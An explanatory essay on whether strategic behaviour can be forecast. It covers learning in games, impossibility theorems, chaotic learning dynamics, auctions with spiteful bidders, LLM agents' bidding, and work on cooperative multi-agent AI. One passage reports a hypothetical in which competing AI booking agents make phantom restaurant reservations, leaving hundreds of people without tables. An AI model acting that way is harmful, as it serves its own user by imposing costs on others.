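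The strongest test is validation on withheld data, or out-of-sample prediction. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's learning model, a very simple simulation of a population, passed such a test. Its simplicity suggests that a forecaster may need to simulate the population without reproducing much of each person's thinking.

In simulations by Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2008) and others, cooperation spread more easily when some agents had many more neighbours than others. These simulations assumed that agents imitate neighbours who score better. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro et al., 2012) reports an experiment with over 1,200 people, some on a regular grid and others on a network where the number of neighbours varied widely. The varied network did not promote cooperation. Players responded to what their neighbours did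 but seemed to ignore how much those neighbours earned, so the imitation rule did not describe their behaviour.

*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) then compared several update rules and found that only one, based on reinforcement learning, reproduced how people had played. This rule is an improvement because it matches both individual behaviour and the overall cooperation rate. But the researchers already knew the experimental results when they compared the rules, so the rule still needs to be tested by using it to forecast a new experiment before anyone runs it.

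## The view that some outcomes cannot be predicted at all

Some theorists think certain forecasts would fail however good the model was. Economists have argued that players who try to predict each other can keep spoiling each other's predictions. Physicists have argued that the way players learn can be chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting point grows until the forecast is useless. Both groups rely on theorems and computer models, so the strength of their conclusions depends on how closely real players resemble the modeled ones.

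### Beliefs with a grain of truth

The economists were responding to an encouraging theorem about games that repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, and always does what it thinks is best. After every round, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that under one condition these players eventually forecast each other's play accurately. Because each player is then choosing the best reply to an accurate forecast, they also reach a Nash equilibrium.

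The condition, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, is that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy its opponent is really using. Suppose an opponent alternates between heads and tails, and a player gives this strategy a probability of 1% and fair coin tosses 99%. Every round that fits the pattern doubles the odds in favour of alternation. After seven rounds the player thinks alternation is slightly more likely than not, and after 14 it is more than 99% sure. If it had given alternation no probability at all, it would have kept expecting coin tosses forever.

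The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* explains that it is also enough for a player to give positive probability to every set of histories that has a positive chance of occurring, which is a weaker condition than guessing the exact strategy.

If players could easily meet this condition, ignorance about motivations would be a temporary problem. A corollary in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who don't know each other's payoffs, but begin in an equilibrium of Harsanyi's kind, eventually play an equilibrium of the real game, as if they had known the payoffs all along.

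### Matching pennies for ice cream

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a simple game in which this kind of learning fails. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, B buys A a prize, and if they don't, A buys B one. When every prize is a dollar and both players want only money, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads with probability 1/2. Neither can guess the other's next move, but each knows the probability of heads, and Foster and Young require no more than that for a good prediction.

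They then change the prizes. A wins an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. B wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which way the pennies differ. Each player knows how much it likes its own prizes but not how much the other player likes theirs. The game still has an equilibrium, but each player's probability of choosing heads in it depends on the other's tastes. Neither player can calculate its own probability, so they have to learn by playing.

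Foster and Young first explain why this fails for players who care only about the next round:

1. Suppose B has been alternating and is due to play tails. A predicts tails and wants to match, so A plays tails for certain.
2. If B is also good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads. A's prediction was wrong.
3. The same happens with any pair of definite predictions, because A wants to match and B wants to differ. Both can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random.
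4. A rational player chooses at random only if it is exactly indifferent between heads and tails. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 12.7%, for example, B's liking for the four outcomes has to satisfy one particular equation.
5. After ten rounds B has seen one of a finite number of histories, so it can have reached only a finite number of predictions. B's tastes could take any value within a range, and the chance that they exactly satisfy one of these equations is zero.

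So in every round, at least one player thinks its opponent might well take one action when the opponent is certain to take the other.

The full theorem also covers players who care about the future and so might experiment or search for longer patterns. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, where one player gains what the other loses, if every equilibrium gives each action a positive probability. Each player's payoffs change once, by small random amounts that only that player can see. The players may have any initial beliefs, any degree of patience and any learning rule based on the moves they observe. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the player's average squared error doesn't fall to zero, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

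Even the best possible beliefs don't let B predict A's next move. Suppose B's forecast is correct on average over all the opponents whose tastes could have produced A's moves so far. Some of those opponents are certain to play heads next and the rest are certain to play tails, so a 50% forecast of heads can be wrong about every one of them even when exactly half will play heads.

The proof depends on two idealised assumptions. The first is that tastes vary continuously, so each exact taste has a probability of zero and no belief about it can contain a grain of truth. If there were only 1,000 possible tastes, each could have a positive probability, and Kalai and Lehrer's corollary could apply. The second is perfect rationality, which makes a player switch completely from heads to tails over the slightest difference in value. Players in the quantal response model described earlier choose almost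 at random when they are nearly indifferent, and an opponent could probably learn how often they choose each side by counting.

Foster and Young also limit their claim to predictions made by the players. An outside observer may still find regularities in average behaviour, so their theorem does not show that every model fails.

### The conflict between learning and optimising

The economist John Nachbar had already argued in 1997, as Foster and Young recount, that players who optimise tend to behave in ways their opponents' beliefs exclude. Suppose that in matching pennies each player believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. Let all the prizes be equally valuable, although the players don't know this about each other. A starts with a slight suspicion that B favours heads, and B with a slight suspicion that A favours tails. If each updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule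 and plays its best reply, the first 11 rounds could go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | H |
| B | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H | H |

A plays 3 heads, then 7 tails, then 11 heads, with each run four rounds longer than the one before. Neither player randomizes. In round 6, B puts the chance of tails at 47%, although A is certain to play tails. B also assigns zero probability to runs that grow by four rounds forever, so even the weaker version of Kalai and Lehrer's condition fails.

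B could adopt richer beliefs that allow for long runs. But B would then exploit those runs, and A would need still richer beliefs to foresee this exploitation. Nachbar argues that it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that also includes the best replies to those beliefs.

The overall frequencies are much easier to forecast than the individual moves. By the end of the 50th run, after 5,050 rounds, A has played heads 49% of the time. Foster and Young note that this way of learning, which game theorists call fictitious play, always leads to the equilibrium frequencies in games like matching pennies.

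With programs, Nachbar's difficulty arises because an opponent can run any ordinary prediction program and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Computer scientists have found a theoretical way round this, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions such as "Will this program play heads with a probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. Suppose a program asks that question about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but the rules allow the oracle to answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program plays heads with a probability of exactly one half.

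Agents with access to the oracle can hold beliefs about every strategy that programs using it could follow, and the best replies to those beliefs are also among those strategies. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, used this to construct a large class of strategies that contains a grain of truth. His agents use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts on it for a while. Leike proved that these agents approach approximate equilibria in any unknown environment that a computer could simulate, even one with several agents.

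This shows that suitable beliefs exist, but no real player could use them. Leike's class is only "limit computable". A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but it can't in general determine when the guesses have settled.

### Learning without knowing what others want

Nachbar's players and Foster and Young's are rational, but players who follow cruder learning rules can also fail to reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed this for a large class of rules without assuming any rationality. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's current behaviour, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning rules are uncoupled, because people can see what others do much more easily than why they do it. Hart and Mas-Colell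 proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule always leads to Nash equilibrium, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

In one of their examples, three players each choose between two actions. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time. If player 3's payoff for one of its two ways of differing from player 1 rose from 1 to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of choosing one of the actions would rise from 50% to about 52%, even though player 1's own payoffs hadn't changed.

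If player 1 is at 52% and the other two are at 50%, the players are at the altered game's equilibrium, so a rule that works must keep player 1 where it is. Player 1 can't tell the altered game from the original, so it must also stay at 52% in the original, where that is a mistake. The same applies to the other two players. No player directly corrects its own error, and Hart and Mas-Colell prove that some small departures from equilibrium must then grow.

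Some uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in several kinds of games. One is the two-player zero-sum game, where a player can work out its opponent's payoffs from its own. Another is any game that players can solve by repeatedly removing dominated actions.

Players can also reach an equilibrium by random search. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), each player needs to remember only the last two rounds. A player repeats its action if no one changed actions between those rounds and its own action is a best reply to the others'. Otherwise it picks an action at random. If a game has an equilibrium in which no one randomises, players who all follow this rule will eventually find such an equilibrium and stay there. In games where equilibrium requires randomising, similar rules with longer memories bring the long-run frequencies of play close to an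 equilibrium.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, because all the players have to play the equilibrium by chance two rounds in a row. If each player has two actions and there is one equilibrium, this takes about a million rounds on average with 10 players and about a trillion with 20.

Players also have little reason to follow such a rule. Take two altruists who each put a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff and therefore face Chicken. If both search at random, each is equally likely to end up as the one who defects, which it values at 5, or the one who cooperates, which it values at 2.5, for an average of 3.75. If one of them instead defects in every round, the other can settle only on cooperating, and the player who always defects gets 5. More generally, Schipper (2015) proved in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* that no uncoupled rule that leads to equilibrium in all games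 is one that every player would want to adopt if the others did. The result holds even if the rule only has to work in games with two players and two actions each.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

Learners can also aim for something easier than a Nash equilibrium. A player using a no-regret rule looks back at the rounds in which it chose a certain action and works out how much better, on average, another action would have done in those rounds. It adjusts its behaviour so that this shortfall eventually disappears, whatever the other players do. It doesn't have to predict anyone's next move or know anyone else's motivation.

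If all the players learn in this way, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria, which are the outcomes a mediator like the one in Bergemann and Morris's method could produce. Hart and Mas-Colell find it interesting that uncoupled rules can guarantee correlated equilibrium, which involves coordination, but not Nash equilibrium, which doesn't.

The guarantee makes it possible to calculate limits on average play. For the motivations introduced earlier, with regret measured by how each player values the outcomes, they are:

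| Players and game | Long-run limit on average play |
|---|---|
| Two selfish players, Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect in nearly every round |
| Matching pennies for a dollar | Each of the four combinations occurs in about 25% of rounds |
| Two altruists with w = 1/2 | Both cooperate in at most 50% of rounds and both defect in at most 20% |
| Two fairness-minded players with α = β = 1/2 | One exploits the other in at most about 22% of rounds |

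These limits don't help much in predicting the next move, except for selfish players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who will almost certainly defect. In matching pennies, the next move could be heads or tails, although the average is known almost exactly. A forecaster also has to know the players' motivations to calculate the limits, and has to be right that the players learn in this way. Schipper's objection also applies, because his result covers rules that lead to correlated equilibria.

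### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

In a chaotic system the present completely determines the future, but small differences between starting points grow exponentially. If errors double every ten rounds, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity being measured after about 200 rounds. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only another 100 rounds.

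*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) reports chaos in a model of two simple learners playing rock-paper-scissors. Each learner keeps a score for each move, adds the rewards it gets, lets old scores fade at a fixed rate, and plays high-scoring moves more often. They play many times between adjustments, so luck averages out and the model is deterministic. If the scores don't fade and both learners adapt at the same speed, the model becomes a version of the replicator equation.

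A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but the two learners can value a tie differently. When both value a tie at 0 and their scores don't fade, their strategies move in regular patterns. When one values it at 0.5 and the other at −0.5, some starting points lead to regular patterns and others to chaos. Sato and Crutchfield then made the scores fade by 1% at each step and kept the first learner's value for a tie at 0.5. The strategies repeated in a cycle when the second learner valued a tie at 0.025, and were chaotic when it valued a tie at −0.365.

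The Nash equilibrium in all these cases is to play each move a third of the time. The learners may never settle there, but if their memory of past rounds doesn't fade and no move drops out of use, their average play over time equals the equilibrium. A forecaster could therefore predict almost exactly how often each move will be played over the next million rounds, even if their forecast for the next hundred is quite wrong.

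### Games with 50 moves

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated two-player games at random to test how common chaos is beyond one specially chosen game. They gave each player 50 possible moves and drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. The players used a learning rule much like the one above, which economists have fitted to experiments with people.

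In some games the players settled on fixed strategies. In many others they cycled or behaved chaotically, and a move that had been popular for a while could later fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Learning usually settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, and was usually unstable when the two players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with values estimated from experiments and concluded that real decisions may well be near or inside the chaotic region, though most of those experiments used much simpler games.

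Galla and Farmer also measured how many independent directions the chaos had, because this determines whether anyone could learn to predict it. A forecaster without a model can look for a past moment that resembled the present and see what happened next. If a good match must be within a tenth of the full range in every direction, finding one requires roughly 100 past observations for two directions and about 10²⁰ for 20 directions. They therefore conjecture that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past data.

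These results still allow a useful forecast of the kind of behaviour to expect. Galla and Farmer's chart shows whether learning will probably settle down, given how the payoffs are related and how quickly the learners forget. They suggest that any real game can be placed on the chart, because its payoffs could have come from a random draw, but this seems too optimistic. The Prisoner's Dilemma could also come from a random draw, yet it has a dominant action that learners find with little trouble. Most real games have some structure of this kind, so chaos is probably less common in them than in random games.

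*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the method to games with more than two players. Players whose interests conflicted were more likely to end up in cycles or chaos as their number grew. Players with similar interests had many stable outcomes, with no way to tell in advance which one they would reach.

Trying to predict others can itself cause instability. In *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, agents competed for a resource and moved according to their own forecasts, and even a little foresight made them unlikely to settle. When forecasters were few, they did better than the agents that didn't look ahead, but they lost this advantage when most agents were forecasting.

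### Who wins when many agents learn

*Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud, 2024) models hundreds of agents, each with only two options, such as buying and selling. Every pair of agents has its own relationship, which is drawn at random and never changes. One agent may gain from making the same choice as another or the opposite one, and the other agent may or may not gain from the same thing. The agents learn from their past rewards.

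When agents had long memories and every relationship was fully mutual, meaning that both agents affected each other equally, they settled into stable choices with an average reward of about 1.40. The theoretical maximum is about 1.53, but the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of agents. When relationships were much less mutual, the agents never settled, even though their environment stayed the same.

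The researchers then ran the same game twice from different starting points and checked whether the same agents did well both times. In small groups, an agent's rewards in the two runs were somewhat correlated. The average correlation was proportional to N^−0.85, where N is the number of agents, so having ten times as many agents reduced it by about 86%. In a very large group, knowing who won the first time would barely help predict who would win the second.

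They conjecture, based on a similar model of magnetic materials, that the same would happen if the starting point stayed fixed and the relationships changed slightly. They did not measure this in the game. If the analogy holds, a 10% change in the relationships would reshuffle the winners in groups much larger than about 1,000 agents, and a 1% change would do so in groups much larger than about a million.

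Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the winners "totally unpredictable", even when all the relationships are fixed and known. This is fair if the forecaster doesn't know the starting point. It is also fair over long periods if the agents sometimes choose at random, because the group then stays near one arrangement for a long time before moving to a completely different one. But it is too strong for the version without random choices, because anyone who knew both the relationships and the exact starting point could run the program to find the winners.

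Other outcomes are easier to forecast in larger groups. When relationships are mutual, the researchers expect the spread of rewards to be nearly the same in every large group, whatever the starting point. A tax authority could forecast how many firms will do badly, but an investor couldn't predict which ones.

### If every motivation were known

Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other because each lacks a fact about the other. An outsider who knew both players' tastes, initial beliefs and learning rules could forecast every move in the short-sighted version of the game, because neither player ever randomises. The 11 rounds in the table above come from such a forecast. The outsider would have to keep the forecast secret, though, because if both players read that B will play tails, A will play tails to match, and B will foresee this and play heads.

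The version with dollar prizes shows that knowing each other's motivations would help the players too. They could play the equilibrium from the start and correctly predict each other's probabilities. But the next move would then be a fair coin toss, and learning more about either player's motivation wouldn't let anyone guess it correctly more than half the time.

Chaos and large groups can limit prediction even when every agent's motivations are known. Sato and Crutchfield, Galla and Farmer, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues all fixed every reward in advance. Their agents are hard to forecast because small differences in the starting point greatly change the outcome. In practice, measurements of motivations also contain errors, and small errors in the rewards may reduce a forecast's accuracy as much as small errors in the starting point.

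This sensitivity is weaker when the agents' motivations are strong or shared. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' game, agents whose own preference for one option is strong enough choose it whatever the others do. If every agent instead gains enough from matching the majority, they all quickly learn to make the same choice, though a forecaster may still not know which of the two options they will choose.

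## The view that rules should be designed so that motivations matter less

Someone who can't predict how players will behave may still be able to change the rules of the game. In mechanism design, economists choose the rules of an auction, election or market so that it produces a good outcome with a wide range of players. The safest rules give each player a dominant strategy, one that is best for that player whatever the others do. Dominant strategies lead selfish players to a bad outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a designer can also use them to make honesty the best choice.

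### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values an item at 60 and cares only about its own gain, which is 60 minus the price if it wins and zero if it loses. Its gain from three possible bids would be:

| Highest rival bid | Bid 50 | Bid 60 | Bid 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
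| 45 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 55 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bid determines whether the bidder wins, but the highest rival bid sets the price. For a bidder who values the item at 60, bidding 50 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and then the bidder misses a bargain. Bidding 80 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 80, and then the bidder overpays. An honest bid is never worse than any other, so the bidder doesn't need to know what the rivals want or believe. The economist William Vickrey, who described this auction in 1961, wrote of "a considerable saving in mental strain" (quoted in Bartling and Netzer, 2014, *An Externality-Robust Auction*).

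In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the same bidder does need to forecast rivals' bids. An honest bid of 60 would gain nothing even if it won. If the only rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50, the best bid is 30. If the rival never bids more than 20, a bid just above 20 is enough to win.

### A bidder who wants the rival to pay more

The argument for honesty assumed that the bidder doesn't care what happens to its rivals. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) studies bidders who dislike a rival's gain. Suppose the bidder who values the item at 60 dislikes each point a rival gains as much as it likes each point it gains itself. Its one rival bids honestly and is equally likely to value the item at any amount from 0 to 100.

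If the spiteful bidder raises its bid b by one point, it has about a 1% chance of winning an item it would have lost, which is worth 60 − b to it. There is also a (100 − b)% chance that the rival still wins but pays one point more. These effects balance when (60 − b) + (100 − b) = 0, so the best bid is 80.

Compared with an honest bid, a spiteful bid reduces the bidder's own average gain from 18 to 16 and the rival's from 8 to 2. The seller's average revenue rises from 42 to 48. One time in five, the rival's value is between 60 and 80, and the item goes to the spiteful bidder, who values it less.

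The best bid again depends on the rival. If the rival's value couldn't exceed 80, the best bid would be 70 instead of 80. If the rival were equally spiteful, Morgan and colleagues' formula gives an equilibrium bid of about 73.

When two bidders are equally spiteful, both raise their bids by the same rule, so the one with the higher value still wins. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* analyses bidders who differ in how spiteful they are, in which case the one with the higher value may not win.

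Revenue forecasts also depend on bidders' motives. With two selfish bidders whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, first-price and second-price auctions both raise about 33 on average. If both bidders are as spiteful as the one above, the first-price auction raises about 44 and the second-price auction about 56. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham found in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2005) that the second-price auction raises more whenever bidders are at all spiteful but still care about their own profit.

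There is good evidence that some people bid this way. Bartling and Netzer had people bid in pairs over 24 rounds, with a new partner each time. In the second-price auction, they bid about 10% above their values on average. They still bid about 4% above their values against a computer, which has no earnings to reduce, so spite probably explains much, but not all, of the overbidding.

In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) told losing bidders the highest bid so far, which let them spitefully raise the winner's price without any risk of winning. The losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so they had no need to win. Of 45 people, 13 raised the price as much as possible at least half the time, and 14 left it unchanged at least half the time. A model that assumed everyone had the average amount of spite would describe few of them well.

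### Rules that resist spite

Spite may also have affected Israel's 2020 auction of 5G spectrum licences, in which the Cellcom group paid 30% more than a competitor for a worse bundle. "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us," Cellcom's chief executive wrote. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) use this case in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* to ask which rules would keep bidders honest even if they wanted to hurt each other whenever they could do so without losing anything themselves.

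They prove that only one kind of rule does this for a single item without making honest bidders risk a loss. The seller offers the item to the bidders in a fixed order, at prices set in advance, and the first to accept gets it. For example, the seller might offer it to A at 50 and, if A refuses, to B at 40. B can't affect A's price, but if A values the item at 55 and B at 90, A gets it. If the seller also insists on treating bidders alike, or on never selling to anyone but the highest bidder, the only rule left is never to sell the item.

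This result is strict because it requires honest bidding to be the best choice even when the bidders know each other's values. A bidder who has to guess the others' values risks winning at too high a price. If the spiteful bidder above gave the rival's gain a weight of 0.01 instead of 1, its best bid would be about 60.4. A second-price auction can therefore work well when bidders are only slightly spiteful, but the seller has to know that they are.

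Bartling and Netzer tested a different auction, in which the winner pays its own bid and every bidder receives a bonus that depends only on what it bid, such as 12.25 for a bid of 50 and 31.60 for a bid of 80. An honest winner pays exactly what the item is worth to it, so its whole profit comes from the bonus, which rivals cannot affect. On average, participants bid their values. However, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, and although the seller doesn't need to know about bidders' spite, it has to know how values are distributed to set the bonuses.

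Protecting against unknown motives can also cost money. In *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences* (2016), Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues studied trade between a buyer and a seller. Under the rules that earn the seller most when both are selfish, a buyer who values the good highly can reduce the seller's profit by understating that value, and lose almost nothing by doing so. Some buyers in their experiment did this, perhaps because they disliked the unequal split. This stopped under rules that prevented each trader from affecting the other's payoff.

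The protective rules earn the seller more than ordinary rules only if enough traders have social motives. In the experiment too few did, and the ordinary rules made more money. In a similar experiment on income tax, the required number was lower and the protective rules did better. A designer therefore needs to estimate how common such motives are to decide whether to protect against them.

### Voters with three options

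Elections are harder to protect than auctions. Suppose 100 voters choose between A, B and C, and the candidate with the most votes wins.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C |
| 35 | B, C, A |
| 20 | C, B, A |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with 45 votes. If C's supporters, who prefer B to A, vote for B instead, B wins with 55. But if B's supporters also try to stop A by voting for C, B gets 20 votes, C gets 35, and A still wins, so each group needs to forecast what the other will do.

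The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits how well voting rules can prevent dishonest voting. It covers rules that use ranked ballots, without any element of chance, to pick one winner from at least three possible winners. If voters may submit any ranking, every such rule either always lets the same voter decide the winner or sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot.

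This limit doesn't apply to the second-price auction because the theory restricts how bidders can rank outcomes. It assumes that they want to pay less and don't care who else wins or at what price, an assumption that spiteful bidders violate.

Under some voting rules, voters can't gain by lying, for a similar reason. If three committee members want budgets of 10, 30 and 70 and the rules select the middle figure, the member who wants 70 can't raise the result by asking for 100. But this works only if each member prefers budgets closer to their own figure. A member who would rather have no project than a half-funded one may gain by lying.

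### Misreporting when honesty is optimal

People may not be honest even when honesty is their best strategy. Many school and job placement systems use deferred acceptance. Applicants rank programmes, and the system proposes each applicant to their first choice. Programmes provisionally keep the applicants they like best and reject the rest. The system then proposes the rejected applicants to their next choices, and the process repeats until no proposals are left. An applicant loses nothing by listing a long shot first, because later proposals get the same consideration as earlier ones.

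*The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* reports that applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, which use this method, often stated that they would rather not receive funding. In a laboratory experiment, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found that people misreported more when they expected to be less desirable to the other side (*Strategic Behavior in a Strategy Proof Environment*). *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) reports that 63% of students at one American medical school would let how competitive they thought they were affect their ranking at least moderately.

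These applicants may misunderstand the method, or they may want something it doesn't account for, such as avoiding the disappointment of rejection. Either way, a forecaster who assumes their lists match their preferences will misjudge what they want.

LLM agents, large language models that choose actions to carry out an instruction, can make similar mistakes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of what the item was worth to it, whether the winner paid the first, second or third-highest bid. In an auction where the price rose steadily and bidders chose when to leave, all four main model families in the study followed the simple rule of staying in until the price reached a set limit. Newer models in the study often derived the right answer in the sealed auction or just stated that honest bidding was best, so some of these mistakes may disappear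 as models improve.

The choice of model can matter as much as the rules. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one model from the Llama family bid its exact value in all 30 runs of an auction that rewarded honesty, while another did so only once. The outcome was still efficient every time, so a designer could have predicted the winner but not the bids.

### AI systems that help to choose the equilibrium

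Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make a broader case for changing how agents interact instead of trying to forecast what they will do. They call an approach to AI "solipsistic" if it assumes the world won't react to the system. In their example, three competing AI booking systems each do their own task well, making phantom restaurant reservations to secure seats for their users. But restaurants overbook in response, prices rise to match demand that doesn't exist, and hundreds of people can't get a table even though there are empty ones.

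They give three reasons why better forecasting would not solve this. First, nobody has data on how people will respond to a system that has never operated at such a scale. Second, people react to forecasts, a problem that also appeared in Foster and Young's theorem. Third, the agents' strategies can combine in too many ways. With 20 agents and ten strategies each, there are 10²⁰ combinations.

These reasons limit exact forecasts more than rough ones. If only the number of agents using each strategy matters, the 10²⁰ combinations shrink to about ten million. Forecasts can also work in situations that are only somewhat new. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's learning model predicted cooperation in experiments it had not been fitted to, though those experiments resembled the ones used to build it. The arrival of a powerful AI system might not resemble anything in the data.

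Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to build AI that takes part in cooperation. By cooperation they mean the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. This includes designing the rules for bidding, reputation and communication between AI agents, and revising them as the agents adapt. They add that even a perfect forecast wouldn't make it legitimate for an AI system to steer people towards an outcome, because people must be able to contest decisions that affect them.

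### The gap between testing and deployment

Trivedi and colleagues define the train-test-deploy gap as a system's performance on historical data minus its performance once others have responded to it. A separate test set doesn't reveal the gap if it comes from the same historical data. Suppose a booking system can pursue seats at three levels of aggression, and its scores are as follows:

| Aggression | Score on past data | Score after others adapt | Gap |
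|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | 54 | 16 |
| 3 | 80 | 44 | 36 |

A developer who saw only the scores on past data would choose level 3, which does worst in practice. Trivedi and colleagues call a system self-undermining when a change that improves its training performance makes its deployed performance worse. They prove that this happens if the other agents' reactions harm the system more than the change directly helps it.

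Reactions can also be helpful. A system that plays tit-for-tat gives even selfish partners a reason to cooperate, so it could do better after others adapt than it did on past data. The proof shows that optimising as if the world were fixed can backfire, but finding out how often it does requires empirical evidence.

Trivedi and colleagues propose measuring the gap with dynamic evaluation, in which the system's counterparts change their strategies in response to its behaviour. For example, a partner might always cooperate at first but switch to tit-for-tat after a match in which the system defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a system that always defects scores 50 in the first ten-round match and one that always cooperates scores 30. A one-match test would therefore rank the defector higher, even though over five matches it scores 50 + 4 × 14 = 106 and the cooperator scores 150.

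The evaluator has to decide how the counterparts learn, how deeply they reason about the system's reasoning about them, and which kind of equilibrium the test should measure. The counterparts could be simulated agents, people who return for several sessions, or adversaries that learn from each failed attack. Scores also have to be comparable across runs and across groups of counterparts. Trivedi and colleagues say no existing approach meets all their requirements.

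Anyone who builds such a test also has to predict how real people and systems will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this when they ask whether a simulated population would respond as a real one does. If the simulated partners forgive too easily, defection will do better in the test than it would in practice.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

Researchers in performative prediction answer the claim that reactions make forecasting impossible by treating a forecast's effect as part of what they are forecasting. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the goal as finding models that work well on the data their own use produces.

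Suppose an app publishes the percentage of commuters it expects to use a bridge, and when it forecasts p%, (80 − 0.6p)% use it. If the app forecasts 80%, many people avoid the bridge and only 32% use it. If it forecasts 50%, exactly 50% use it. If the app starts at 80% and then uses each result as its next forecast, usage will be 32%, then 61%, 44% and 54%, gradually approaching 50%. If usage fell by more than one point for each point added to the forecast, the errors would grow instead, but an accurate forecast would still exist.

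The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts how three later scholars replied by showing that an accurate forecast exists in principle if the outcome responds continuously to it. Without continuity, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. For example, if everyone avoids a bridge when the forecast is above 50% and uses it otherwise, no published percentage will come true.

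*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) goes further and shows that an algorithm can always efficiently find forecasts that are statistically reliable even though they influence the outcome. It also warns that these forecasts aren't always desirable. In the earlier population with 85% fair-minded players, a published forecast that nobody will cooperate would come true if everyone believed it. So would a forecast that 85% will cooperate, and only this second forecast leads to a good outcome.

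Prediction is therefore still possible when agents react to forecasts, though their reactions can let the forecaster choose the equilibrium. This supports Trivedi and colleagues' argument about legitimacy more than their argument about prediction. They also point out that performative prediction usually involves one forecaster and one responding population, whereas they are concerned with many strategic agents who respond to each other over time.

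### Objections to the proposal

Trivedi and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable AI could learn to predict everyone's reactions. They answer that decades of better modelling haven't produced reliable long-term forecasts of financial markets, and that a system modelling others who are also modelling it must stop the regress at some point. They also cite failures of language models in repeated games, but results from one set of models can't show whether greater capability would help. Finding out would require giving the same test to successive generations of models.

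Their own case also relies on prediction. They describe the ways people, institutions and algorithms will adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". Anyone designing rules to improve behaviour needs at least this sort of forecast of how agents will respond.

Another objection is that one well-aligned system would be easier to oversee than many interacting systems, which can fail in more ways. Trivedi and colleagues reply that even a single system will have to deal with people, institutions and other algorithms once it is in use. This is a good reason to test the system in those interactions, but it doesn't show that a group of systems would be easier to control.

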